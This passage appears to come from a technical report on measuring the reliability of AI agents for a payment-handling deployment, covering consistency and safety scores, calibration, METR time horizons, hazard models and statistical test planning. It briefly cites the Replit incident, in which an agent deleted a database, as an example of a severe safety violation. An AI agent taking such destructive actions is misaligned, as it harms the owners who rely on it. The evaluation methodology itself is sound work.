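Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and treat it as a separate condition that the agent has to meet, because an average could hide rare disasters. If an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%, a good consistency score should not make up for the catastrophes.

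This does not fully solve the problem, because the safety score is an average. An agent that commits one highest-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits four minor violations in 100 tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, which is also 0.99. If the severe violation were a deleted database and the minor ones were skipped formalities, no owner would consider the two agents equally safe, so the owner needs the number of violations at each severity level.

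Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their measures could have given early warning of incidents such as the Replit database deletion. That is plausible, but they only matched the measures to failures that were already known and did not test the agents involved.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that gets everything right is consistent by definition, and it can be fully confident every time without being wrong.

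Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but call it "practically vacuous", because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and benchmarks keep getting harder. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, as the patchy and erratic agents do.

Their data partly support both sides. The four most accurate agents also have the four highest reliability scores, but an agent with 50.3% accuracy has a reliability of 0.80, higher than the 0.73 of an agent with 52.8% accuracy.

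The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, at least for consistency. An agent with an average success rate of μ must have a true outcome consistency of at least (2μ − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so the score can barely distinguish between very accurate agents. Their remaining failures can still differ greatly in severity.

### Calibration and discrimination

An owner who cannot list the hard tasks in advance might ask the agent to identify them. Whether this works depends on two properties of the agent's stated confidence, and either can be present without the other.

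An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence, and likewise at other levels. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology* page describes how the team measures this. It sorts the results into ten bands of confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band:

Calibration = 1 − Σ (share of results in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

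Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. AUROC measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every success had higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks and states 90% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is the same for successes and failures, so its discrimination is 0.5. Another agent might state 60% confidence for every success and 50% for every failure. Those percentages are far too low for its successes and too high for its failures, but the owner could catch every failure by handing over every task below 55%.

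For deciding which tasks to give to people, discrimination is therefore the more important property. Suppose an agent fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks and the company has enough staff to review the 200 with the lowest confidence:

| Discrimination | Failures among the 200 reviewed | Failures among the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 20 | 80 |
| 0.75 | about 50 | about 50 |
| 1 (perfect) | 100 | 0 |

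The middle row assumes that the confidence scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. Reviewing a fifth of the work then lowers the failure rate on the unreviewed tasks from 10% to about 6%. This improvement is useful but small compared with the risk reduction factor of 335 that the payment company needs.

No agent in the tracker averages above 0.75 on discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it completes from those it fails. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has a discrimination of only 0.54, so its confidence is almost useless for choosing which tasks to review. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page reports that discrimination has not improved consistently in recent models, although calibration, the match between confidence and actual success rate, has improved noticeably.

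Rabanser and colleagues found that on the airline tasks, using most models' confidence to decide which results to accept worked no better than chance. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which had a modest ability to identify their own failures. On GAIA, most models had at least some ability to do this.

In these tests, agents stated their confidence after finishing the task. The payment company would have to ask for the agent's confidence after it had prepared a payment but before it sent the money, and would need to test whether the answers were as good at that point.

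The company can send disputed invoices to people without using the agent's confidence. Confidence would be more useful for finding the few dangerous cases among 9,000 routine invoices. If the agent failed at random on routine invoices, nothing about an invoice could predict a failure, and any warning would have to come from what happened during the run.

### From reliability scores to an integrity level

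Rabanser and colleagues do not offer their scores as a substitute for the formal requirements of safety standards. Those requirements presuppose a definition of failure, an operational profile and operating conditions, which in their view agents in general still lack. A company can supply all three for one use, but the published scores will not reflect its choices. The GAIA score, for example, weights every question equally.

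The scores also have no unit, so an overall reliability of 0.84 cannot be converted into dangerous failures per demand or per hour. Two agents with that score could have quite different failure rates, because the score combines failures with differences in running costs, wording and confidence. Equal weights are convenient for ranking agents, but they are not based on an analysis of harm.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before putting an agent into production. This could help screen out poor candidates, much as the MLCommons ladder does, but it would not replace a target derived from the harm.

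The raw results are more useful to an assessor than the scores. Suppose the payment company tests 100 realistic changes of bank details five times each and records five harmful payments in the 500 runs. The estimated failure probability is 0.01 however those five are spread. If they occurred on five different requests, the danger may extend throughout that class of task. If all five occurred on the same request, the company should find out what was unusual about it and how often similar requests arrive. The estimate would then depend on a single task, and would have been zero if the tester had left that task out.

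## Setting a limit on task length

The payment agent mishandles about 5% of disputes over missing deliveries and 35% of disputes over contract terms. Suppose a clerk needs 20 minutes for the first kind and three hours for the second. If the company assigned people every dispute that would take a clerk more than an hour, the agent would mishandle 5% of the disputes it still received, instead of 20%. A length limit is attractive because the company can estimate a task's length before the agent starts, even if it can't tell which tasks the agent will fail.

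The usual measure for setting a limit on task length is the time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which an agent's predicted success rate falls to a stated value. An agent with an 80% horizon of one hour is predicted to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a human expert an hour. In principle, an owner who needs 99% success could look up the agent's 99% horizon and assign it only tasks up to that length.

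### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays skilled professionals to do its software tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. If it has no reliable human times, it estimates the length. It then runs each model on every task several times and fits a logistic curve:

success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, an agent that succeeds on half of its one-hour tasks would succeed on a third of its two-hour tasks. A METR note from March 2026 gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

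horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A time horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a batch of 200 routine invoices is 200 short tasks, even if the batch takes a clerk all day.

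The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) by Cotra, a member of METR's staff.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
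| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In early March, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had raised its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to about a fifth. The January figures predate the correction.

The intervals widen because METR has few tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. METR had human completion times for only five of those 31. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

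METR's newest results are from November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models are still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. An assessor should therefore not apply a horizon measured on programming tasks to disputed invoices, which need judgement.

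### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% ones. It explains that it would need many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. If faulty scoring rejected correct answers on 2% of the tasks, a perfect agent would score 98% and would seem to have no 99% horizon.

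METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons. Even if that is right, an owner would still have to calculate today's 99% horizon from a curve fitted mostly to much lower success rates.

### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve than METR's. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. In survival analysis, the chance of failing in the next moment, given that no failure has occurred yet, is called the hazard. A constant hazard makes success halve at regular intervals, as a radioactive material decays:

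success(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

One way to derive this curve is to treat a task as a chain of small steps that must all go right. Doubling the length of the task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

To find the horizon for a success rate p, set success(t) equal to p and take logarithms of both sides:

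horizon at p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80% success, this gives 0.223 / 0.693 = 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693, so each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data.

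Ord's model and METR's curve give similar task-length limits for success rates near 50% but very different ones for high success rates. The table shows both for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1/3: 3 h 52 min | 1/69: 10 min | 1/693: 1 min |
| METR's curve, slope 1 | 1/4: 3 h | 1/99: 7 min | 1/999: 43 s |
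| METR's curve, slope 0.8 | 1/5.7: 2 h 7 min | 1/312: 2 min | 1/5,600: 8 s |

The longest and shortest estimates differ by a factor of 1.8 at 80% success, 4.5 at 99% and 8 at 99.9%. An owner whose agent must succeed 99.9% of the time could therefore use the same 50% horizon to justify a limit of either a minute or eight seconds.

Small changes in the data have a similar effect. METR's March note implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6 and a 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. This happened because removing the few failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. The 80% horizon rose to just over two hours, and the implied 99% horizon would rise to about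 four minutes.

There may also be no task short enough for the agent to succeed 99.9% of the time. METR tried a version of its curve in which the agent fails even the easiest tasks 0.5% of the time, and this version predicted the results of tasks left out of the fit about as well as the original did. If this version is right, the agent's success rate cannot exceed 99.5% however short the task, so it has no 99.9% horizon.

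### Whether agents get safer as they go on

Ord noticed that human success fell more slowly as tasks got longer than a constant hazard would predict. The people in METR's data succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing their mistakes, or that the average might mix people of different ability.

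Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task:

success(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve. The hazard is constant if the shape k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. The estimate was below 1 for every model tested, which suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the start of a task.

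This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard means more success on very long tasks than a constant one would, but less on short tasks. With k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, or 37 seconds for the agent with a 12-hour horizon.

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and METR's curve for another seven, so the fits did not settle which curve to use. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 largely independent tasks.

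### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

In November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao proved that these curves cannot show whether the hazard decreases during a task, because the long and short tasks in METR's data are different tasks, each with only one length.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are hard and half are easy. The agent has a constant hazard on both kinds, with a 50% horizon of one hour on hard tasks and 16 hours on easy ones. Its average success rates are then:

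| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |

The average falls by 27% over the first hour and by 20% over the second, but by only about 6% an hour between four and eight hours. The agent's hazard is constant within each task. It seems to become more dependable as it goes on because nearly all of the successes on longer tasks are on easy tasks, which have a low hazard.

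Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Ruiqi Zhao proved that any METR curve with a slope of 1 or less is also the average of some mixture of constant-hazard tasks. The same is true of any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. The hazard could even rise within every task and still produce the same curve, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because they produce identical curves.

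This matters to an owner deciding when to supervise an agent. If the hazard really fell during each run, the owner could sensibly watch the first part closely and relax later. But if the tasks are a mixture, an agent three hours into a hard dispute is as likely to go wrong as it was at the start.

### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once helps, because every run of a task faces the same difficulty. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 25% of the time if the task is hard and 92% of the time if it is easy, or 58% on average. A single run of a two-hour task has the same average success rate, because with a constant hazard, two one-hour runs expose the agent to as much risk as one two-hour run. This holds for any mix of hard and easy tasks.

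Ruiqi Zhao generalises this to the case where success on each task follows a Weibull curve of shape k. The chance that two runs both succeed at length t then equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t. The hazard is falling if this matching length is more than twice t, and rising if it is less. The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length.

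The main analyses of METR's data gave no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the basic analysis of the newer data, nine of the ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes had confidence intervals that included only rising hazards. But when Ruiqi Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten did.

Even the stronger result depends on the further assumption that the first steps of a long task are no harder than they would be if the task ended there. If they are harder, long tasks may fail more often for that reason, not because the agent's hazard rises. A record of only whether each run succeeded is usually not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

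### Doubling the number of steps

Ruiqi Zhao tested that assumption with chains of arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplied the previous result by one coefficient and added another. A 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. In each experiment, the model attempted 100 chains eight times at each length.

In the pilot, the small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but got the same steps right in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. The drop was between 9.5 and 15.5 percentage points in all the comparisons with this model. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in 96-step tasks than in 48-step tasks.

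Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. The model made more mistakes when it received lists for 48 steps, even though it had to report only 24 results and the longer lists added only 144 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text). On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect, and asking for more steps also seemed to matter.

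The experiments tested two small models on one artificial task without tools, so the size of the effect may be quite different for agents. But the results show that an assessor can't safely calculate the success rate on a long task by multiplying success rates from short ones. For example, a dispute may be harder from the first step if it comes with a 60-page contract instead of a two-page summary.

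Splitting the work did help. When Ruiqi Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rates returned to the level of a short task. The payment company could divide a long dispute in the same way, but someone would have to verify each part's result before the next part began. The target would still apply to the whole payment, not to each part.

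### Choosing a limit from measured results

The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily with task length outside that range. Lowering a limit from 30 minutes to 5 might therefore exclude many useful tasks and barely improve the success rate.

The human times are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

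The type of work may matter even more. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published for work inside their own companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is one commentator's calculation, but even a gap a tenth as large would make a published horizon useless as a safety limit.

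An assessor should therefore rely on success rates measured on the owner's own tasks, separately for each task class and band of lengths. The payment company could sort its disputes into bands that should take a clerk up to 20 minutes, 20 minutes to an hour, and one to three hours. It would set the limit at the top of the longest band that meets the target, provided every shorter band meets it too. If it has tested no disputes longer than three hours, it has no basis for allowing a four-hour one. It also can't use an 80% success rate on three-hour disputes to claim 99% on short ones.

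The company should sort its test disputes by the length staff estimate in advance, because nobody will know the true length when a new dispute arrives. The measured rate for the shortest band will then include any failures that occur because staff mistook a three-hour dispute for a 20-minute one.

The results must also use the company's own definition of a dangerous failure. A limit based on METR's horizons could be too strict, because they count harmless failures, or too lenient, because they leave out harm done during completed tasks.

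## Testing enough to support the target

The payment company needs a guard that misses no more than about 3 in 1,000 harmful payments. Suppose a tester sends the guard 200 harmful payments and it catches them all. A guard that misses one in 100 would still have a 13% chance of doing the same. The tester needs to send enough harmful payments that a guard with that miss rate would be unlikely to catch them all.

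### Tests without a failure

If a guard misses each harmful payment with probability p, and the tests are independent, its chance of catching n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester chooses n so that a guard exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

The 3 is about the natural logarithm of 20. For 99% confidence, it is replaced by the natural logarithm of 100, so n ≈ 4.6 / p. The table applies both rules to the payment guard and to the upper, least strict edge of each SIL band.

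| Target | Rare demands: tests for 95% confidence | Rare demands: tests for 99% confidence | Frequent demands: operation for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 46 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 460 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 34,000 years |
| Payment guard (3 in 1,000) | 1,000 | 1,530 | – |

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes two meanings of "95% confidence". In the classical reading, software that is worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. In the Bayesian reading, the assessor considers it 95% probable that the software meets the limit, given the tests and the assessor's prior beliefs. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the number of tests required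 under the two readings differs by only one.

All 1,000 tests have to be harmful payments, because those are the guard's demands. The agent makes only 33.5 harmful payments a year, so collecting enough from normal operation would take about 30 years. The company therefore has to construct most of the tests, for example from past mistakes and forged requests. It also needs a separate test on good payments to measure false alarms.

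### What an observed failure does to the total

If the guard misses a payment during the test, it may still meet the target, but the tester needs more evidence to show it.

| Misses observed | Total tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,580 |
| 2 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 2,580 |

The tester has to choose one of these rows in advance. Suppose the company plans 1,000 tests but extends them to 1,580 if it sees one miss. A guard exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

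A plan that allows no misses also rejects many good guards. A guard that misses one payment in 1,000 is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a miss. If the plan instead runs 2,580 tests and allows up to three misses, the guard's chance of passing rises to 74%. The extra tests are probably worth running if building another guard would be expensive.

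If the developer repairs the guard after a miss, the count starts again, since *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that evidence from an earlier configuration may no longer be valid.

### Why tests alone cannot show very low rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what an assessor can predict from a perfect test record alone. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor started with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is:

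t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An assessor could give even odds of a billion failure-free hours only after observing a billion. An assessor who wants even odds of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that the system will run a million hours without failing.

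Finding and fixing faults does not get around this, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time. This less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much total testing. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would be good grounds for ruling that out.

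In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made the same point with an aircraft system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

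Butler and Finelli also described an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 16 days. They considered this irrelevant to flight control, where a computer handles about ten inputs a second, and pointed out that someone also has to check whether each answer is correct.

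The payment guard, with one demand every 11 days, is much closer to the exception. At ten seconds a test, one copy could run the 30,000 tests needed for the upper edge of the SIL 4 band in three and a half days. But the company would take about 900 years to receive 30,000 real harmful payments, so somebody would have to invent nearly all the test cases and guess what future harmful payments will look like. For agents, realistic tests with trustworthy answers are usually scarcer than computer time.

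According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but another part states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability with such tests is very difficult.

### Combining tests with a stated belief

An assessor who knows something about the guard before testing it can use a Bayesian calculation to combine that knowledge with the test results. A full calculation needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements about the prior. It uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the worst result.

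Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the basic version. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than ε, an engineering goal that is stricter than the required limit b. After n independent tests without a failure, the worst prior puts all of θ at ε. It puts the rest just above b, because a guard that only just misses the target is the bad guard most likely to pass. The confidence that the guard meets the limit is then at least:

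θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the payment company's engineers aimed for a guard that misses at most 3 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit. The number of tests depends on how far the assessor believes they succeeded:

| Confidence before testing that the goal was met | Tests without a miss for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,900 |
| 50% | 1,090 |
| 80% | 580 |
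| 90% | 280 |

A sceptical assessor therefore needs more tests than the classical 1,000, and a confident one needs fewer. Salako and Zhao found that the result is very sensitive to failures. If the assessor with 80% confidence sees one miss, in the worst case that 80% may have rested entirely on the possibility that the guard never fails. The miss rules this out and leaves the assessor with no confidence. To recover from a miss, the assessor must also state a lower limit for the failure probability. With a lower limit of one in 100,000, a single miss raises the required total from 580 tests to about 2,430.

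The same approach can forecast how software will perform in future use. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case chance that software handles its next m demands without failure, given any record of past successes and failures. For the assessor with 80% confidence, the chance that the guard catches all of the next 34 harmful payments, about a year's worth, is at least 79% before any tests and at least 98.7% after 1,000 tests without a miss.

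The worst prior depends on the claim being assessed. For this forecast, the worst prior puts the remaining 20% of the probability at a miss rate of about 1.4 in 1,000, instead of just above 3 in 1,000. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe the method's conservatism as relative. An assessor who changes the claim has to find the worst prior again.

Bloomfield and Rushby show that if an assessor is 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, then after n hours without a failure, the worst-case chance of surviving the next 10n hours is about 96%. Nearly all of that figure comes from the assessor's initial confidence, since the chance was already at least 95% before the first test. The result therefore does little to overcome the limits that Littlewood and Strigini found.

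A company might be able to defend such a belief about a short rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts, but it would struggle to defend it about a guard that is itself a language model.

### Dividing tests between task classes

If the company sets a separate target for each task class, each class needs its own 3 / p tests. The number does not depend on how common the class is. Under the rule that each class may have at most one harmful payment in 100,000 with the guard in place, the totals are:

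| Task class | Share of payments | Permitted misses by the guard | Tests without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invoices | 90% | 1 in 50 | 150 |
| Changes of bank details | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Disputed invoices | 1% | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |

The company can avoid the tests in the last row by having people handle disputes. Changes of bank details would make up 95% of the remaining 3,150 tests, although they are only 9% of payments. If the company shows separately, with 95% confidence, that the guard meets each of the two remaining limits, it can be at least 90% confident that the guard meets both.

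A different division of the tests is best for estimating the agent's overall failure rate. Zhao suggests importance sampling, in which testers run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then correct for this by counting each failure as w / q, where w is the case's share of real use and q is its share of the tests. If disputes are 1% of payments but 12% of the tests, each failed dispute counts as about a twelfth of a failure.

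For a fixed number of tests, the estimate is most precise when the number in each class is proportional to:

wᵢ · √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Jerzy Neyman published this rule for surveys in 1934. With the agent's failure probabilities from the operational profile, 3,000 tests would be divided as follows:

| Task class | Tests in natural proportions | Tests under Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Routine invoices | 2,700 | 1,825 |
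| Changes of bank details | 270 | 812 |
| Disputed invoices | 30 | 363 |
| Standard error of the overall failure rate | 0.10 points | 0.06 points |

If the tests were divided in natural proportions, the company would need about 8,100 of them to reach the same precision. The rule depends on the failure probabilities that the tests are meant to estimate, so the company would start with a small pilot and adjust the division as results arrive.

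Testing too few routine invoices can make the estimated overall failure rate much too high. If testers ran only 30 and one failed, that failure would add 3 percentage points to the estimate, when the true rate is about 0.3%.

### Weighted classes and a range of priors

HIP-LLM, the method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed, brings several of these ideas together. The name stands for Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models. It works in four steps:

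1. Count the successes and tests in each task class.
2. Combine each count with a prior that related classes share, so that results in one class also affect the estimates for the others.
3. Repeat the calculation with many priors that the assessor considers reasonable.
4. Weight the classes by the operational profile and report the lowest and highest results.

The assessor can state a prior as ranges rather than exact values, for example a success rate of 80% to 90%, held with as much confidence as 30 to 100 past observations would give. Conservative Bayesian inference reports only the worst result those ranges allow, while HIP-LLM reports the full range of results, so the assessor can see how much the result depends on the prior.

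Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested HIP-LLM on simulated data from four task classes, with 100 to 1,000 tests in each and a true overall success rate of 58.6%. Given the correct weights, HIP-LLM's central estimate ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, with an outer 90% interval from 54.5% to 61.0%. An ordinary calculation with one neutral prior gave 57.8%, with an interval from 54.9% to 60.6%. HIP-LLM's interval was slightly wider because it uses a range of priors.

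Weighting each class by the size of its data set instead, which was the wrong profile, narrowed HIP-LLM's interval to between 55.3% and 59.4%. The result looked more precise, but its central estimates were further from the truth. The assessor can include uncertainty about the weights but must enter it explicitly.

The weights matter more for some models than for others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the two sets of reading questions, so changing the mix from 90:10 to 10:90 lowers its success rate only from 89% to 85%. The same change lowers GPT-4o's success rate from 87% to 59%. An owner who is unsure of the future mix has a good reason to prefer the model with more similar scores on the two sets.

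*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied HIP-LLM to agents that read saved web pages and list a chemical's official hazard codes. No model failed on the chemicals with a single code, in 18 to 20 runs each. The upper estimates of their failure probabilities on these chemicals still differed, at 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%, because the models failed different numbers of times on the chemicals with several codes.

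The best model had no failures in 70 runs on the harder class, but its upper estimate was still 2.6%. The default range includes priors with an expected success rate of only about one in thirteen, which is far too pessimistic for a payment guard. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that these upper estimates are averages that leave out sampling uncertainty. To show that a system meets a limit of 3 in 1,000, an assessor would need many more tests, priors suited to the system, and the outer interval instead of the range of averages.

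### Repeated runs of the same task

All of these calculations assume independent tests. Running one task six times gives six results, but they may be worth little more than one. If an agent is tested on T tasks with k runs each, the equivalent number of independent tests is:

T · k / [1 + (k − 1) · r]

Here r is the correlation between runs of the same task, which equals the variance of success rates between tasks divided by the total variance. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the longer tasks and always failed on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, the variance between tasks is 1/6 and the total variance is 1/4, so r is 0.67.

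With 100 tasks and six runs each, the 600 results are then equivalent to 600 / 4.33, or about 139 independent tests. Running each task a million times would raise that total to only 150.

Counting related tests as independent is a more serious mistake when the assessor is trying to show a low failure rate. Suppose the company tests its guard on 100 harmful payments ten times each and sees no misses. If the guard always treats the same payment in the same way, this is really 100 tests. They support a failure limit of 3 in 100, which is ten times the limit that 1,000 independent tests would support. The same problem can occur with 1,000 different payments if a tester generated them from a few templates.

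Tunctürk and colleagues tested three models ten times on each of nine chemicals. They obtained 267 usable results, which they say are equivalent to between 9 and 267 independent results. GPT-5-mini never failed, but the upper estimate of its failure rate was 3.6% when they counted every run as a separate test and 33.5% when they counted each chemical once. All seven failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash were on one chemical.

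Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference to cases where the assessor doubts that tests are independent. In some of these cases, a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. A plausible reason is that strongly linked tests would also produce a long run of identical results, while scattered failures suggest that outcomes can vary from one test to the next. Salako and Muhammad add that even small departures from independence can greatly change the result.

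### Errors in the answer key and leaked tests

A test also needs an answer key, which lists the correct outcome for each case. If errors in the key cause 1% of tests to be wrongly counted as misses, even a perfect guard can't meet a target of 3 misses in 1,000. The 24 faulty airline tasks in τ-bench show that this problem is realistic. A person can usually correct these errors, like a judge's false alarms, by reviewing every apparent miss.

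Errors in the key that hide the guard's failures are harder to find, because nobody has a reason to review a test that the guard seems to have passed. A forged invoice may look genuine both to the guard and to whoever wrote the key, especially if a similar language model wrote it. Suppose this happens with 2 in 1,000 harmful payments. The guard then misses 0.2% of harmful payments in a way that no test with this key can detect. To claim a total miss rate of no more than 0.3%, the company has to show that the guard misses no more than 0.1% for other reasons, which takes 3,000 tests instead of 1,000. If it happens with 3 in 1,000, no number of tests is enough, because the undetectable misses already add up to 0.3%.

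Leakage has a similar effect. A model may have seen a test and its answer during training, in which case its success shows only that it remembers them. Tunctürk and colleagues used public hazard codes in their study. They told the models not to use general chemical knowledge but could not enforce this, so some correct answers may have come from memory. If a guard had memorised 400 of its 1,000 test payments, the other 600 would support a limit no lower than 5 in 1,000. The company usually cannot tell how many payments the guard has memorised.

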